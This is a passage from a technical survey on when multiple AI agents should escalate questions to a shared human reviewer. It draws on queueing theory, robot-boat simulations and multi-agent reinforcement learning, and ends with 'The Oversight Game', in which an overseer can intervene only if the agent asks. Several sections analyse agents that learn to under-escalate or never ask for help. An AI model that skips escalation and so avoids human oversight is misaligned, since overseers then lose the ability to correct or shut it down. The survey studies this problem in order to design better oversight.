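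The congestion cost explains the gap. Suppose the agents keep to a limit of two, but a third agent joins once anyway. The reviewer takes one unit of time on average to bring the number back to two, and nobody else can join until then. Three agents wait during that time, for a loss of 3. Everything that follows is also delayed by one unit, so the group loses its average benefit of 2.10. The total loss is 5.10, slightly more than the answer's value of 5. But the third agent bears only 3 of this, its own expected wait, so it expects to gain 2 and joins.

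With R, C and μ as before, self-interested agents would use a limit of five whatever the value of λ, but the best limit for the group falls as agents become busier or more numerous. Naor's figures put it at four when ρ is 0.1, three when ρ is 0.5, two when ρ is 1, and one when ρ is 4.

### Tolls, caps and a different order of service

Naor's remedy is a toll p on joining. It produces a limit of n if

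R − (n + 1)C/μ < p ≤ R − nC/μ

To limit the number of agents to two, the toll must be more than 2 and at most 3. With a toll of 2.5, joining is worth 1.5 to an agent if nobody else is there, 0.5 if one other agent is there, and −0.5 if two are. A toll of 2.10, which equals the loss that the third agent causes the others, also works.

For AI agents, the toll can be a deduction from the reward during training. It isn't a real loss to the team, so designers should leave it out when they measure the team's performance. They have to know the load ρ to set the toll, because the right toll is at most 1 when ρ is 0.1 and more than 3 when ρ is 4. If they keep adjusting the toll while the agents learn, they make the environment non-stationary again.

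Naor proved that an operator who sets the toll to maximise revenue never charges too little and often charges too much. In our example, a firm selling the reviewer's time would earn 1.77 per unit of time from a toll of 3 and 1.78 from a toll of 4. It would choose 4, which lets in only one agent at a time, and the total benefit would fall back to 1.78.

Naor's alternative to the toll is an administrative limit on the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for companies that deploy AI agents: a maximum review load for each person, above which the system slows requests down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. A cap of two has the same effect as the toll when all questions are equally valuable. When their values differ, the toll is more selective, because an agent whose answer is worth 10 would still pay 2.5 to join behind two others,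 while the cap would turn it away. This selectivity only helps if the agent's reward reflects how much its question matters.

Hassin showed in 1985 that changing the order of service can achieve the same result without a toll. Newcomers go straight to the front, interrupting whatever the reviewer is doing, and agents may withdraw at any time. The agent at the back delays nobody, because everyone who arrives later goes ahead of it. Acting in its own interest, it therefore withdraws exactly when that is best for the group. But an agent could cheat by withdrawing and resubmitting its question as new, and few people would work well with constant interruptions. *To Queue or Not to Queue* suggests placing each newcomer just ahead of the last agent, which preserves the incentive with fewer interruptions.

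### Learning which reviewer to ask

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies whether queues remain stable when agents learn where to send their requests. It models routers that send packets to servers, which we can read as agents sending questions to several reviewers. In each time step, agent i receives a new question with probability λᵢ and sends its oldest one to a reviewer of its choice. Each reviewer looks only at the oldest question it receives and answers it with probability μⱼ. All unanswered questions go back to their agents, which learn only whether they got an answer. The system is stable if the expected backlog stays bounded.

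A central scheduler can keep the system stable if the fastest reviewer's rate exceeds the highest arrival rate, the two fastest reviewers' combined rate exceeds the two highest arrival rates combined, and so on. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that selfish no-regret learners, whose average regret shrinks towards zero, also keep it stable if the scheduler could handle twice the arrival rates. With less spare capacity, stability is not guaranteed.

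The proof concerns agents whose questions have been waiting a long time. If a reviewer often has no old questions, an agent with an old question would have had priority there, so an agent with low regret must have been getting answers nearly as often elsewhere. Either way, old questions take up at least about half the relevant capacity, so doubling the capacity is enough. The argument depends on reviewers giving priority to older questions. If they pick at random instead, agents with few questions can take up the best reviewers' time and leave busy agents with growing backlogs. For large n, Gaitonde and Tardos construct systems of n agents that fail in this way even though a scheduler could handle arrival rates higher by a factor of about the cube root of n.

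*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), by the same two authors, gives a simple example of the loss. Two agents each receive questions at a rate of 0.51. One reviewer answers at a rate of 1 and the other at 0.49. If both agents always ask the faster reviewer, each gets answers at a rate of about 0.5. Neither has any regret, because the slower reviewer would have given it only 0.49. But 1.02 questions arrive per step and the faster reviewer answers only one, so the backlog grows by about two questions every hundred steps. If one agent occasionally used the slower reviewer, both backlogs would stay bounded. That agent would lose a little at first, but its questions would age and so gain priority with the faster reviewer.

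Patient agents, which choose fixed probabilities to minimise the long-run growth of their own backlogs, need less spare capacity. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that every Nash equilibrium among them is stable if capacity is e/(e − 1) (about 1.58) times what a scheduler needs. This factor comes from collisions. When many agents each pick one of equally many reviewers at random, about 37% of the reviewers receive no requests, so only 63% of the capacity is used. The theorem doesn't show that learners would reach an equilibrium.

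*Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet, 2021) showed that a more patient definition of regret does not by itself guarantee stability below a factor of 2. The paper's algorithm, ADEQUA, is stable at any factor above 1, but its agents cooperate. They share a random seed, so they all explore at the same moments and don't disturb one another's measurements. Each agent estimates everyone's arrival rates and all the reviewers' speeds, then calculates a schedule for the whole group. Their schedules are nearly the same because their estimates are, and each agent uses the shared seed to determine which part to follow.

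Sentenac and colleagues simulated four agents with four servers. When capacity was below the factor of 2, the backlogs of no-regret learners kept growing, while those of ADEQUA levelled off after a learning phase. When capacity was slightly above the factor of 2, both methods were stable, but ADEQUA took longer to learn. The proven bound on ADEQUA's backlog grows exponentially with the square of the number of servers. *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems* (2022) criticises this scaling and the amount of coordination ADEQUA needs before it starts, and proposes another decentralised algorithm.

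All these reviewers return a question immediately if they can't answer it. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each server hold one request for later and doesn't prioritise older ones. If every agent's arrival rate is below one half, a capacity of three times the total arrival rate is enough for no-regret learners. At least twice the total rate is necessary, and the exact factor is unknown.

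### How one human reviewer differs

These factors measure the loss from choosing badly among several servers. With only one reviewer, the agents in Gaitonde and Tardos's model have nothing to choose, since they must send a question whenever they have one. The reviewer is then busy whenever a question is waiting, and any capacity above the total arrival rate is enough to keep the queue stable. Naor's agents choose whether to ask at all, which is the decision that matters for escalation. Their queue is always stable because they stop joining when it gets too long, but in our example they still waste 15% of the possible benefit. A bounded backlog is therefore weak evidence that agents are using a reviewer well.

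People also don't work at a fixed rate with fixed quality. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a human team that checks AI output, where missed errors come back later as extra work. It shows that as the queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to let riskier output through unchecked and to spend less time on what they do check. If this applies to escalations, a long queue reduces the value of each answer as well as delaying it, and the third agent in our example would impose a loss of more than 2.10 on the others.

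Uneven answer times add to the delay. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the average wait is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. Naor's exponential service times have c = 1. If most questions take a minute but a few take an afternoon, c might be 2, and the average wait would be 2.5 times as long as with Naor's service times for the same total work.

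Agents may not see the queue for free either. *Queues with inspection cost* (2025) analyses customers who can pay to learn the queue's length, and finds that changing this price often affects total welfare more than changing the reward for service. It lists multi-agent learning in such queues as future work.

### Too few requests

Agents ask too rarely if they bear the cost of asking but not the harm of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that can either carry out a task, at the risk of an error that costs c_w, or hand it to a human, whose labour costs c_l. The total expected cost is lowest if the agent escalates whenever its probability of being right is below

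1 − c_l/c_w

With the earlier figures of 5 minutes for an answer and 40 minutes to repair an error, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 87.5% sure. If the designers count only 10 of the 40 minutes against it, because another team does most of the repairs, its threshold falls to 50%. When it is 80% sure, it then guesses to save a 5-minute question, even though guessing leads to an average of 8 minutes of repairs. If none of the repair time counts against it, it never asks.

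Unlike the frozen learners described earlier, this agent estimates its own reward correctly, so more exploration would not help.

Congestion, by contrast, lowers the right threshold. If each question also delays the other agents by 2 minutes in total, the threshold should be 1 − 7/40, or 82.5%. An agent that ignores this delay but bears the full 40-minute loss from an error still uses 87.5%, so it asks too often. Ignoring the delay and bearing only part of the loss cancel out if the agent bears about 29 of the 40 minutes, but designers would hit on that figure only by luck. Naor similarly calls leaving customers to themselves correct "only rarely and accidentally".

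Agents can also ask too rarely when an answer helps others. If one coding agent asks which time zone the company uses and writes the answer in a shared file, no other agent has to ask. In a comparable case in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, commuters choose between a bus and a shuttle, and each person who takes the shuttle benefits its other passengers. Over a range of arrival rates, the best outcome is for everyone to take the shuttle, but that outcome is not an equilibrium because commuters ignore the benefit to others. Naor notes that in some cases a subsidy for joining is better than a toll.

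Requests can also come too late. Baudin, Scarsini and Venel (2023), in *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems*, study agents that each receive one new job per period and choose when to submit their jobs to a single server. The agents want to avoid waiting in the queue, so they prefer to submit late, but a job that misses the deadline incurs a penalty and returns in the next period. If the penalty is high enough, the number of unfinished jobs stays bounded, both for agents that play an equilibrium of each period and for certain no-regret learners. Some jobs can still be late in equilibrium, even when the server has time for all of them and any agent could avoid lateness by submitting early.

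### Correcting the reward

A charge per request corrects over-asking but makes under-asking worse. An agent that already guesses too often because it doesn't pay for its errors would guess even more. It needs a penalty for errors, or a subsidy if its questions help others. (A later section covers planners that price the reviewer's attention separately for pairs of agents.)

A common reward can correct both problems if it includes the harm from errors as well as everyone's delays. In Naor's queue, it would also rule out poor equilibria like those in the climbing game, because the agents decide one at a time and all see the same queue. Whenever their joint policy isn't the best one, some agent can raise the common reward by changing what it does at a single queue length.

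However, the common reward is harder to learn from. The value of joining includes the effect on later arrivals, so it changes as those agents learn. The signal is also weak. In our example, a third agent that joins lowers the group's total by only 0.10, and it would have to detect this among the random gains and losses of all the others. With a toll of 2.5, it would learn from its own results alone that joining is worth −0.5, but the designers would first have to work out the right toll.

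## Simulation: boats learning when to call one operator

In Naor's model, a customer who leaves the queue loses only the service, but a robot that decides not to wait for help may break down. Raeissi and Farinelli, whose robot boats served earlier as an example of a Dec-MDP, added this risk to Naor's model and let the boats learn, entirely in simulation, when to call a human operator. The work appeared in the 2017 conference paper *A Balking Queue Approach*, Raeissi's 2018 doctoral thesis *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications*, and the 2019 journal article *Cooperative queuing policies for effective scheduling of operator intervention*.

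### Five boats and one operator

Five boats have to visit 30 locations on a body of water. Now and then, an event interrupts one of them:

| Event | What the operator does | Chance of failure without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low battery | sends the boat to a station to recharge | 0.9 |
| Dangerous area ahead | steers the boat by remote control | 0.4 |
| Risk of losing the connection | allows or forbids the boat to go further | 0.2 |

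The boat can join the operator's queue and wait, or balk, which means carrying on without help. The operator takes requests in order of arrival. If a boat balks and fails, the operator has to spend extra time fixing the problem.

Events arrive at random, on average one every 4 seconds (0.25 per second). The operator takes about 3.7 seconds on average to resolve a request (0.27 per second). That is very quick for someone steering a boat by remote control, but the ratio of the two rates matters more than the units. If the boats sent every request, the operator would be busy about 93% of the time.

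A boat's local state consists of the number of locations it still has to visit and its condition (working, waiting, failed, or facing one of the three events). The boats use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Each training episode lasted 20 events, and each model trained for just over 4,000 episodes, which took 88 to 95 hours. At one event every 4 seconds, 80,000 events take about 89 hours, so the simulator probably ran in real time.

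### The reward

If N boats are waiting when an event occurs, the boat concerned receives:

- 1 − (N·μ̄ + t) for joining, where t is the average time needed to resolve the request;
- −2·μ̄/λ̄ + N for balking and failing;
- 0.3 for balking and coming through unharmed.

Here λ̄ is the event rate. Raeissi and Farinelli define μ̄ as the average service time, which would be 3.7 seconds. But they also write that in the simulation it equals the μ that generates the service times, and that is the rate of 0.27. The two readings lead to different behaviour. Taking t to be equal to μ̄, joining has the higher immediate reward as long as the number of boats already waiting is no more than:

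| Event | If μ̄ = 3.7 | If μ̄ = 0.27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low battery | 4 (always join) | 2 |
| Dangerous area | 2 | 2 |
| Losing the connection | 0 | 1 |

The first column looks more sensible. With μ̄ = 0.27, a boat that fails while three others are waiting receives −2.16 + 3 = 0.84, which is more than the 0.3 for coming through unharmed. The +N term is odd on either reading, because it raises the reward for failing when the queue is long, which is when a lengthy repair holds up the most boats.

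On both readings, a boat that joins the queue is penalised for its own expected wait but not for the delay it causes the boats behind it. Naor's customers join too often for the same reason. Raeissi and Farinelli describe the learned strategies as cooperative, but strictly speaking the boats are playing a game in which each receives only its own reward.

### Hiding and showing the queue

Raeissi and Farinelli compared three models with the same reward:

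- A team learner keeps a single Q-table for all five boats and sees all their local states.
- Independent learners with a hidden queue each see only their own local state.
- Independent learners with a visible queue also see how many boats are waiting.

After training, each model went through 30 test runs. The boats that saw the queue earned 56% more reward as a team than the boats that didn't, and waited 40% less on average. They also cut idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-come-first-served queue that every boat always joins.

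The waiting time is easier to interpret than the reward, because adding a constant to every reward would change the 56% without changing which team did better. Raeissi and Farinelli also show only one learning curve per model, so their error bars seem to measure variation between test runs but not between training runs. A second round of training might have given somewhat different figures.

Some gain was almost certain, because the reward for joining depends directly on N, and a boat that can't see N has to average over all queue lengths. The experiment measures the loss from this averaging in one setting.

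The team learner reached about the same reward during training as the boats with a visible queue, but it learned more slowly and did worse in the tests, even though it had more information. Raeissi and Farinelli explain that the boats are all alike, so it matters how many are waiting but not which ones. When two of the other four boats are waiting, the team learner treats the six possible pairs as different situations, and it splits each one further by how many locations every boat has left.

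Each boat gets far more experience per situation than the team learner does. If each boat starts with six locations, a boat that can see the queue decides in at most 90 situations (three events, one to six locations left, and zero to four boats waiting). It makes about 16,000 decisions in training, or nearly 180 per situation. The team learner makes about 80,000 decisions but has more than a million joint states, so it can have acted in at most 8% of them.

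With enough training, the team learner should catch up. It might even overtake the others, because its single table also includes the rewards of boats that arrive later, so it could learn how much one boat's request reduces the other boats' rewards. The result is good evidence that a short summary of the state helps when experience is limited, but we can infer little from it about whether independent learners would still be ahead after a hundred times as much training.

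The right summary also depends on the agents. Queue length works for identical boats whose requests take about the same time. If some requests take far longer than others, an estimate of the wait would be more useful than the queue length.

### How much of the saving needs learning

A queue that every boat always joins is a weak standard of comparison. In earlier experiments, Raeissi tested a fixed formula that involves no learning. Under this formula, a boat is readier to join if the event is more likely to cause a failure, and less ready if the queue is long or it has many locations left. One boat then learned by Q-learning while the other four kept to the formula. Finally, all five boats used the policy that this boat had learned. Each mission had 30 requests, and the figures are averages over 20 runs:

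| Rule | Total waiting time | Requests balked | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served; always join | 356 s | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest job first; always join | 256 s | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed formula | 139 s | 34% | 14% |
| One boat learns, four use the formula | 163 s | 28% | 9% |
| All five use the learned policy | 209 s | 10% | 1% |

The fixed formula cut waiting by 61% compared with first come, first served. The later independent learners cut it by up to 68% in a somewhat different test, with 20 events per mission instead of 30. So most of the saving may come from allowing boats to balk, and a designer with a rough idea of the failure rates could get much of it without any learning. Raeissi points out that the simulation favours the queues without balking, because a waiting boat never fails. In reality, a boat with a low battery could run out of power in the queue.

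Boats that used the learned policy waited longer than boats that used the formula, but they almost never failed. The reward explains this. In these earlier experiments, a boat received 1/N for joining a queue of length N, −2 for a failure and 0.3 for balking safely. Even when the event was a risk of losing the connection, balking was worth 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.16 on average, so joining gave a higher expected immediate reward at every queue length. For the later experiments, Raeissi converted failures into time and included them in the reward, instead of treating their number as a separate goal. That makes it hard to tell how many extra failures came with the shorter waits.

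### Changes in the workload

Raeissi and Farinelli also changed the operator's speed midway through training. From episode 2,150, the service rate rose from 0.27 to 0.37 in one experiment and fell to 0.17 in another. At 0.17, events arrive faster than the operator can resolve them, so the boats have to handle some of them alone. The team's reward jumped when the operator sped up and dropped when the operator slowed down, then levelled off both times. The reward also shifted and then levelled off when the mix of events changed, and it settled lower the more often batteries ran low.

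This shows that the learners can adjust to one sudden change in their surroundings, helped by their constant learning rate. But other agents that keep learning are a harder case, since they may react to the adjustment and change again.

Raeissi and Farinelli also tested the boats' learned policies, unchanged, with random noise added to the event and service rates. They report that performance held up under significant noise. The results in Raeissi's thesis are more mixed. The boats were more sensitive to noise in the service rate than in the event rate, and Raeissi suggests that they tolerated event-rate noise partly because each mission had a fixed number of events. Idle time rose considerably when missions had up to 35 events instead of 20. Raeissi also acknowledges that the learned policies showed "some unpredictable patterns" as uncertainty increased, and proposes policy gradient methods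 as a possible remedy.

### One boat decides at a time

A short conference version, *Learning Queuing Strategies in Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), names non-stationarity and credit assignment (working out whose action led to a reward) as the two main difficulties of independent learning. Raeissi and Farinelli argue that their problem's special structure makes it tractable. Each event requires a decision from only one boat, so the reward can go straight to that boat. They also assume that the queue display updates before the next event. In the thesis, Raeissi goes further and compares the whole problem to one large single-agent problem.

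This solves credit assignment and rules out collisions like those in the two-agent reviewer game, but it depends on how fast the display updates. With one event every 4 seconds on average, the chance that another event follows before the display updates is about 2.5% if the update takes a tenth of a second and 22% if it takes a full second.

Requests can also have a common cause. Kaminka and Elmaliach (2006) point out in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots* that when robots depend closely on one another, a single failing robot may lead several of them to call the operator. The failure of a shared test server would have the same effect on coding agents.

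Shared information can itself make agents ask at the same moment. In *When to Ask for Help*, Chung, Milliken and colleagues (2017) simulated teams of five rovers that receive the same signal of how well the team is doing. Each rover uses the signal to judge whether its instructions are still suitable, and asks a human for new ones if they aren't. The rovers follow a policy computed in advance from hand-tuned probabilities, so they don't learn when to ask. Because all five see the same signal, they always agree on when to ask, and nine of the 15 teams made exactly one request during the mission. Asking together is ideal when one answer serves the whole team. If each rover needed its own answer, five requests would arrive at once, and a queue display would have shown none of them in advance.

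### Hidden state or changing policies

The boats that couldn't see the queue did worse, but Raeissi and Farinelli don't report that these boats' learning diverged or cycled. Either the hidden state or the other boats' changing policies could explain the worse performance.

Boats that could see the queue were only slightly exposed to changes in other boats' policies. The reward for joining is based on the expected wait, so a boat that joins behind two others receives the same reward however long it actually waits and whatever the other boats have learned. The other boats' learning can affect it only by changing the queues it finds at later events.

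An experiment could separate the two explanations. All five boats would first train as usual, while the simulator saved every boat's policy after each episode. A new boat would then replace one of them and train with the other four under the following conditions:

| | New boat sees the queue | New boat doesn't see the queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other four use their final policies throughout | neither difficulty | hidden state only |
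| The other four replay their saved policies, episode by episode | changing policies only | both |

In the test runs, the other four boats would use their final policies in every case, so each new boat would face the same partners. The difference between the two columns in the top row measures the harm from hidden state alone, and the difference between the two rows in the first column measures the harm from changing policies alone. If changing policies do more harm in the second column than in the first, the two problems make each other worse.

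The reward should use actual waiting times, because under the existing formula, much of what the other boats do doesn't affect a boat that can see the queue. Each condition would also need many training runs, on a simulator that runs faster than real time. Replayed policies don't respond to the new boat, so a further condition where all five boats learn together would show whether mutual adaptation adds to the harm.

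In Raeissi's earlier experiment, one boat learned and could see the queue while the others kept to the formula, which is close to the condition with neither difficulty. But the experiment had no matching version with a hidden queue, and its reward was too different to compare its results with the later ones.

### Failures that can't be undone

Raeissi and Farinelli accept some failures because each one wastes only a limited amount of time. This is the assumption that fails most clearly for agents that can make irreversible errors, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A reward that lowers the penalty for failure when the queue is long would be especially harmful, because it would encourage the agent to risk failure when nobody is free to help.

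Learning this way would also be unacceptable in live use. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two actions, a boat that prefers to join still balks in 5% of its decisions. Over 80,000 decisions, that is 4,000 random balks. If the three events are equally common, half of these end in failure, so exploration alone causes about 2,000 failures. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but agents trained there depend on its failure probabilities being right, and the boats' designers chose those probabilities by hand.

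A visible queue helps whether or not failures are reversible, but how much it helps depends on whether they are. In the calculation with μ̄ = 3.7, a boat with a low battery should join the queue no matter how many others are waiting, so seeing the queue doesn't change its choice. The same is usually true of an agent that is about to do something irreversible.

Another limitation is that the simulation fixes the arrival and service rates, which is unrealistic even for agents whose mistakes are easy to repair. It models the operator with a random number generator and leaves out fatigue. Raeissi proposes a study with human operators to find out whether a long queue affects their efficiency.

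### Later studies of robots that learn to ask

No independent group appears to have repeated the boat experiment. In later research on robot teams, the individual robot mostly does not decide when to call the operator. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), all the robots share one control policy, and a separate allocation policy assigns a few human supervisors to them. In several studies that Wang and colleagues cite, a scheduler likewise allocates the operator's time.

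*Investigating Human-Robot Teams* (Hong, Igharoro and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting closer to that of the boats. Teams of 5 to 20 simulated robots searched rubble for victims, and 21 people took turns as the operator. The robots learned when to hand over control, with a reward of +10 for a necessary request and −10 for an unnecessary one. With 20 robots, exploration took 195 seconds on average, compared with 1,405 seconds when the operator steered every robot. But this comparison measures the benefit of autonomy as a whole, not of learning when to ask. The robots also took one another's actions into account, so they weren't independent learners, and their reward for a request didn't depend on how many other robots were waiting.

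In the most recent study, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a single robot on records of 134 simulated missions instead of letting it experiment. Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while checking images for another task. With the learned policy, the robot asked for help 10.7 times per session and explored 678 square metres. With fixed rules, such as asking after 12 seconds of barely moving, it asked 17.0 times and explored 596 square metres. Participants also reported a lower workload with the learned policy.

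Learning from records avoids the thousands of failures that trial and error would cause, but the robot can learn only about situations that the records cover. Jiang and colleagues also measured the value of help, which the boat study had assumed. They restarted the simulation from each of 40 saved situations, once with human help and once without, and found that help increased the area explored by 7.7 square metres on average.

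They leave to future work the case where a team of robots competes for one operator, and their reward would need to change first. A robot that asks, gets no answer and remains stuck receives +1, because the request was justified. This does little harm with a single robot, but in a team it would reward every stuck robot for continuing to call an operator who is already busy with another robot.

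## Training experiments: independent learning with neural networks and language models

The boats stored their Q-values in tables, with a separate entry for every situation. An agent that works with code or emails rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a neural network, which can estimate values or choose actions in new situations. Most of the convergence theorems in earlier sections assume tables, so the evidence on neural networks comes mainly from experiments.

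### Independent learners in games

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge has long been a standard test. Each agent controls one unit in a battle, sees only what is near that unit, and receives the same reward as the rest of its team. For years, researchers expected the best results from training with a central critic, which estimates value from the whole state. The critic is needed only during training, because each agent acts on its own observations.

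Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that this extra information was often unnecessary. They trained agents with PPO, a policy gradient method, and gave them a critic that used only each agent's own observations. On several of the 16 maps, this independent PPO did as well as or better than methods with central information. The table gives median win rates after 10 million steps, with figures for the central critic from a paper published at about the same time:

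| Map | Independent PPO | PPO with a central critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6 units against 8 | 60% | 9% |
| 8 units against 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 units against 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 units against 1 | 100% | 100% |

PPO's clipping seems to explain much of this. If an agent currently takes an action with probability 0.5, the training objective gives no extra reward for pushing that probability above 0.6 or below 0.4. Each agent therefore sees the others' behaviour change gradually. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps in the comparison, and a lower learning rate didn't make up for it.

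These agents all used the same network, so they learned from one another's experience and were not fully independent. Agents from competing suppliers couldn't share a network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also suggest that a battle lets agents coordinate step by step, so they don't get stuck as they can in the climbing game, where both have to switch actions at once. Independent PPO can still get stuck this way in other tasks.

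*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) tested a task in which two agents had to communicate because each had to reach a landmark that only the other could identify. Independent learners without memory settled at lower scores than agents with central training. Independent Q-learners with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, caught up with the centrally trained agents. This suggests that hidden state caused much of the gap, because memory helps an agent infer what it can't see but doesn't stop its partner from changing. In a predator-and-prey game, however, independent learners performed well individually but failed to cooperate with their allies.

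### Learning in turn and at different speeds

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the timing of updates alone decides whether agents converge. Three agents each measure a quantity that averages zero and has a variance of 1. Their measurements contain independent errors with a variance of 0.5. Each agent multiplies its measurement by a number Kᵢ, and the team wants the average of the three results to be as close as possible to the true value. Setting the slope of the expected squared error to zero gives agent i's best reply:

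Kᵢ = 2 − (2/3) × (sum of the other two K values)

The best joint choice is 6/7, or about 0.86, for every agent. If all three start at 0 and update together, they move to 2, then to −0.67, then to 2.89. Each agent corrects for the others' last choices without allowing for the corrections the others are making at the same time, so the error grows by a third with each update. If they take turns, the first agent moves to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22. In the next round they move to 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45, and over further rounds they converge to 0.86.

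Nekoei and colleagues prove that when the agents in a team take turns learning, the team's performance always converges, though possibly to a poor equilibrium. The drawback is that only one agent learns at a time. They compromise by letting one agent learn quickly while the others learn slowly, then passing the fast learning rate to the next agent.

The tests covered 12 cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and a simulated warehouse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for independent PPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for independent Q-learning. The PPO version closed 16% to 58% of the gap between independent learners and the best centrally trained ones, depending on the type of task.

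The new method also had more settings to tune, which gave it more chances to score well by luck. When both versions of Q-learning had the same budget of 50 trials, the one with different speeds did better on seven of ten tasks. The improvement therefore looks real but modest. The method also requires all the agents to agree on a schedule in advance, as the theorems about frozen phases do.

Another approach is to give each agent more feedback. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent a network that learned to produce extra rewards from local observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They averaged −24.20 with the learned rewards, −23.19 with ordinary independent PPO, and +1.92 with a central critic.

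Akella concludes that such tasks require central training, but the experiment is too weak to show this. It tested only one task, with three training runs per method, and the centrally trained agents used a different learning rate. Those agents also covered the fewest landmarks, 0.27 on average against 0.96 for independent PPO, which is hard to reconcile with a reward for being on or near landmarks. The paper gives an effect size of 2.84 for the main comparison, but its means and standard deviations imply about 40. The experiment does suggest that extra rewards based on local information add little when the agents lack information about one another.

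### Separate and central critics for language models

Central training takes more compute with language models, because the critic has to process long conversations from every agent. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared separate critics with a central one in writing, coding and game-playing tasks. According to the summary of their results in *History Matters* (2026), separate critics can do well when tasks are short and rewards are frequent, but a central critic works better when tasks are long or rewards are rare.

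An agent learning when to ask a human may need only its own critic if mistakes show up quickly, as when a coding agent guesses the wrong time zone and a test fails a minute later. If nobody notices the mistake until the end of the month, many agents will have worked on the affected report in the meantime, and a critic that has access to only one agent's work can't easily identify which decision caused the error.

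A central critic doesn't solve everything either. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models with a central critic, then gave each agent an extra network that tracks what it can't observe. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions, using correct answers from the simulator. Afterwards it uses only what its own agent sees. The figures are success rates, or scores for matching the correct answer in the two search tasks:

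| Task | One trained agent | Two agents, central critic | The same, with predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering resources | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Combining several sources | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Reorganising files | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

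When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of prediction, predicting hidden facts helped more on five tasks and predicting the partner helped more on the bridge task. Agents that share a reviewer could similarly learn to predict the queue length from a simulator that records it. The test sets were small, with only three maps for the bridge task, and the study had no version with separate critics.

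Central critics can also use information about agents that aren't learning. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work with unfamiliar teammates outside their control. A critic given the teammates' histories as well as the learners' performed as well as or better than one given only the learners'. To do this with agents from several suppliers, a company would need logs from all of the agents.

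Many researchers train agents without a critic. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) calls learning a critic "both difficult and costly" and instead samples a group of attempts. GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, runs the same task several times and rewards each attempt by how it compares with the group's average.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) shows how this can go wrong when agents have separate models. In a three-agent search system, ordinary GRPO produced unusually large updates, and the system learned never to call its search agents. Average accuracy was 28.0%, but rose to 43.8% when the method compared each agent's rewards with that agent's own average instead of a shared one. A shared average can be misleading because an agent that handles only hard questions will usually score below it, even when it does well. The search agents were programs, but an agent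 could learn never to ask a human in the same way. If so, the training method would be the cause, and a better-chosen penalty for using the reviewer's time wouldn't fix it.

A shared reward also creates a free-riding problem, because an agent gets full credit when its teammates do the work. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that MAGRPO, an early version of GRPO for teams, doesn't directly address this.

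Other work from 2026 returns to updating agents in turn. *TeamTR* (2026) cites a proof that agents with different roles must update one after another to guarantee that each round improves the team. *SAT* (2026) offers such a guarantee for language models without a coordinator, using a limit δ on how much each agent may change its policy. This guarantee becomes restrictive as teams grow, because the penalty in its bound is proportional to the sum of √δ over all agents. To keep the same total penalty, ten agents would each need a limit a hundred times smaller than a single agent's.

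*Position* (2026) argues for better handling of conflicts between agents and proposes training agents to learn "when to yield, retry, or escalate". It recommends central training for agents that share rewards and infrastructure, and considers agents from different providers the harder case. When a provider changes one agent's prompt, it changes the environment for all the others, even if nobody is training any of them.

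### The Oversight Game

None of these experiments trained an agent to decide when to ask a person. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, did this with one agent and one overseer. A trained AI system, whose policy stays fixed, proposes an action at each step. A separate layer then decides whether to play, meaning carry out the action, or ask. At the same moment, the overseer decides whether to trust or oversee:

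| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays | the proposed action goes ahead | the proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | the proposed action goes ahead | the overseer can replace it or shut the system down |

The overseer can't intervene unless the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent willing to defer when nobody can force it to. In the main version of the game, both sides receive the same reward:

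R = −λ · [an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask · [the agent asks] − c_over · [the overseer oversees]

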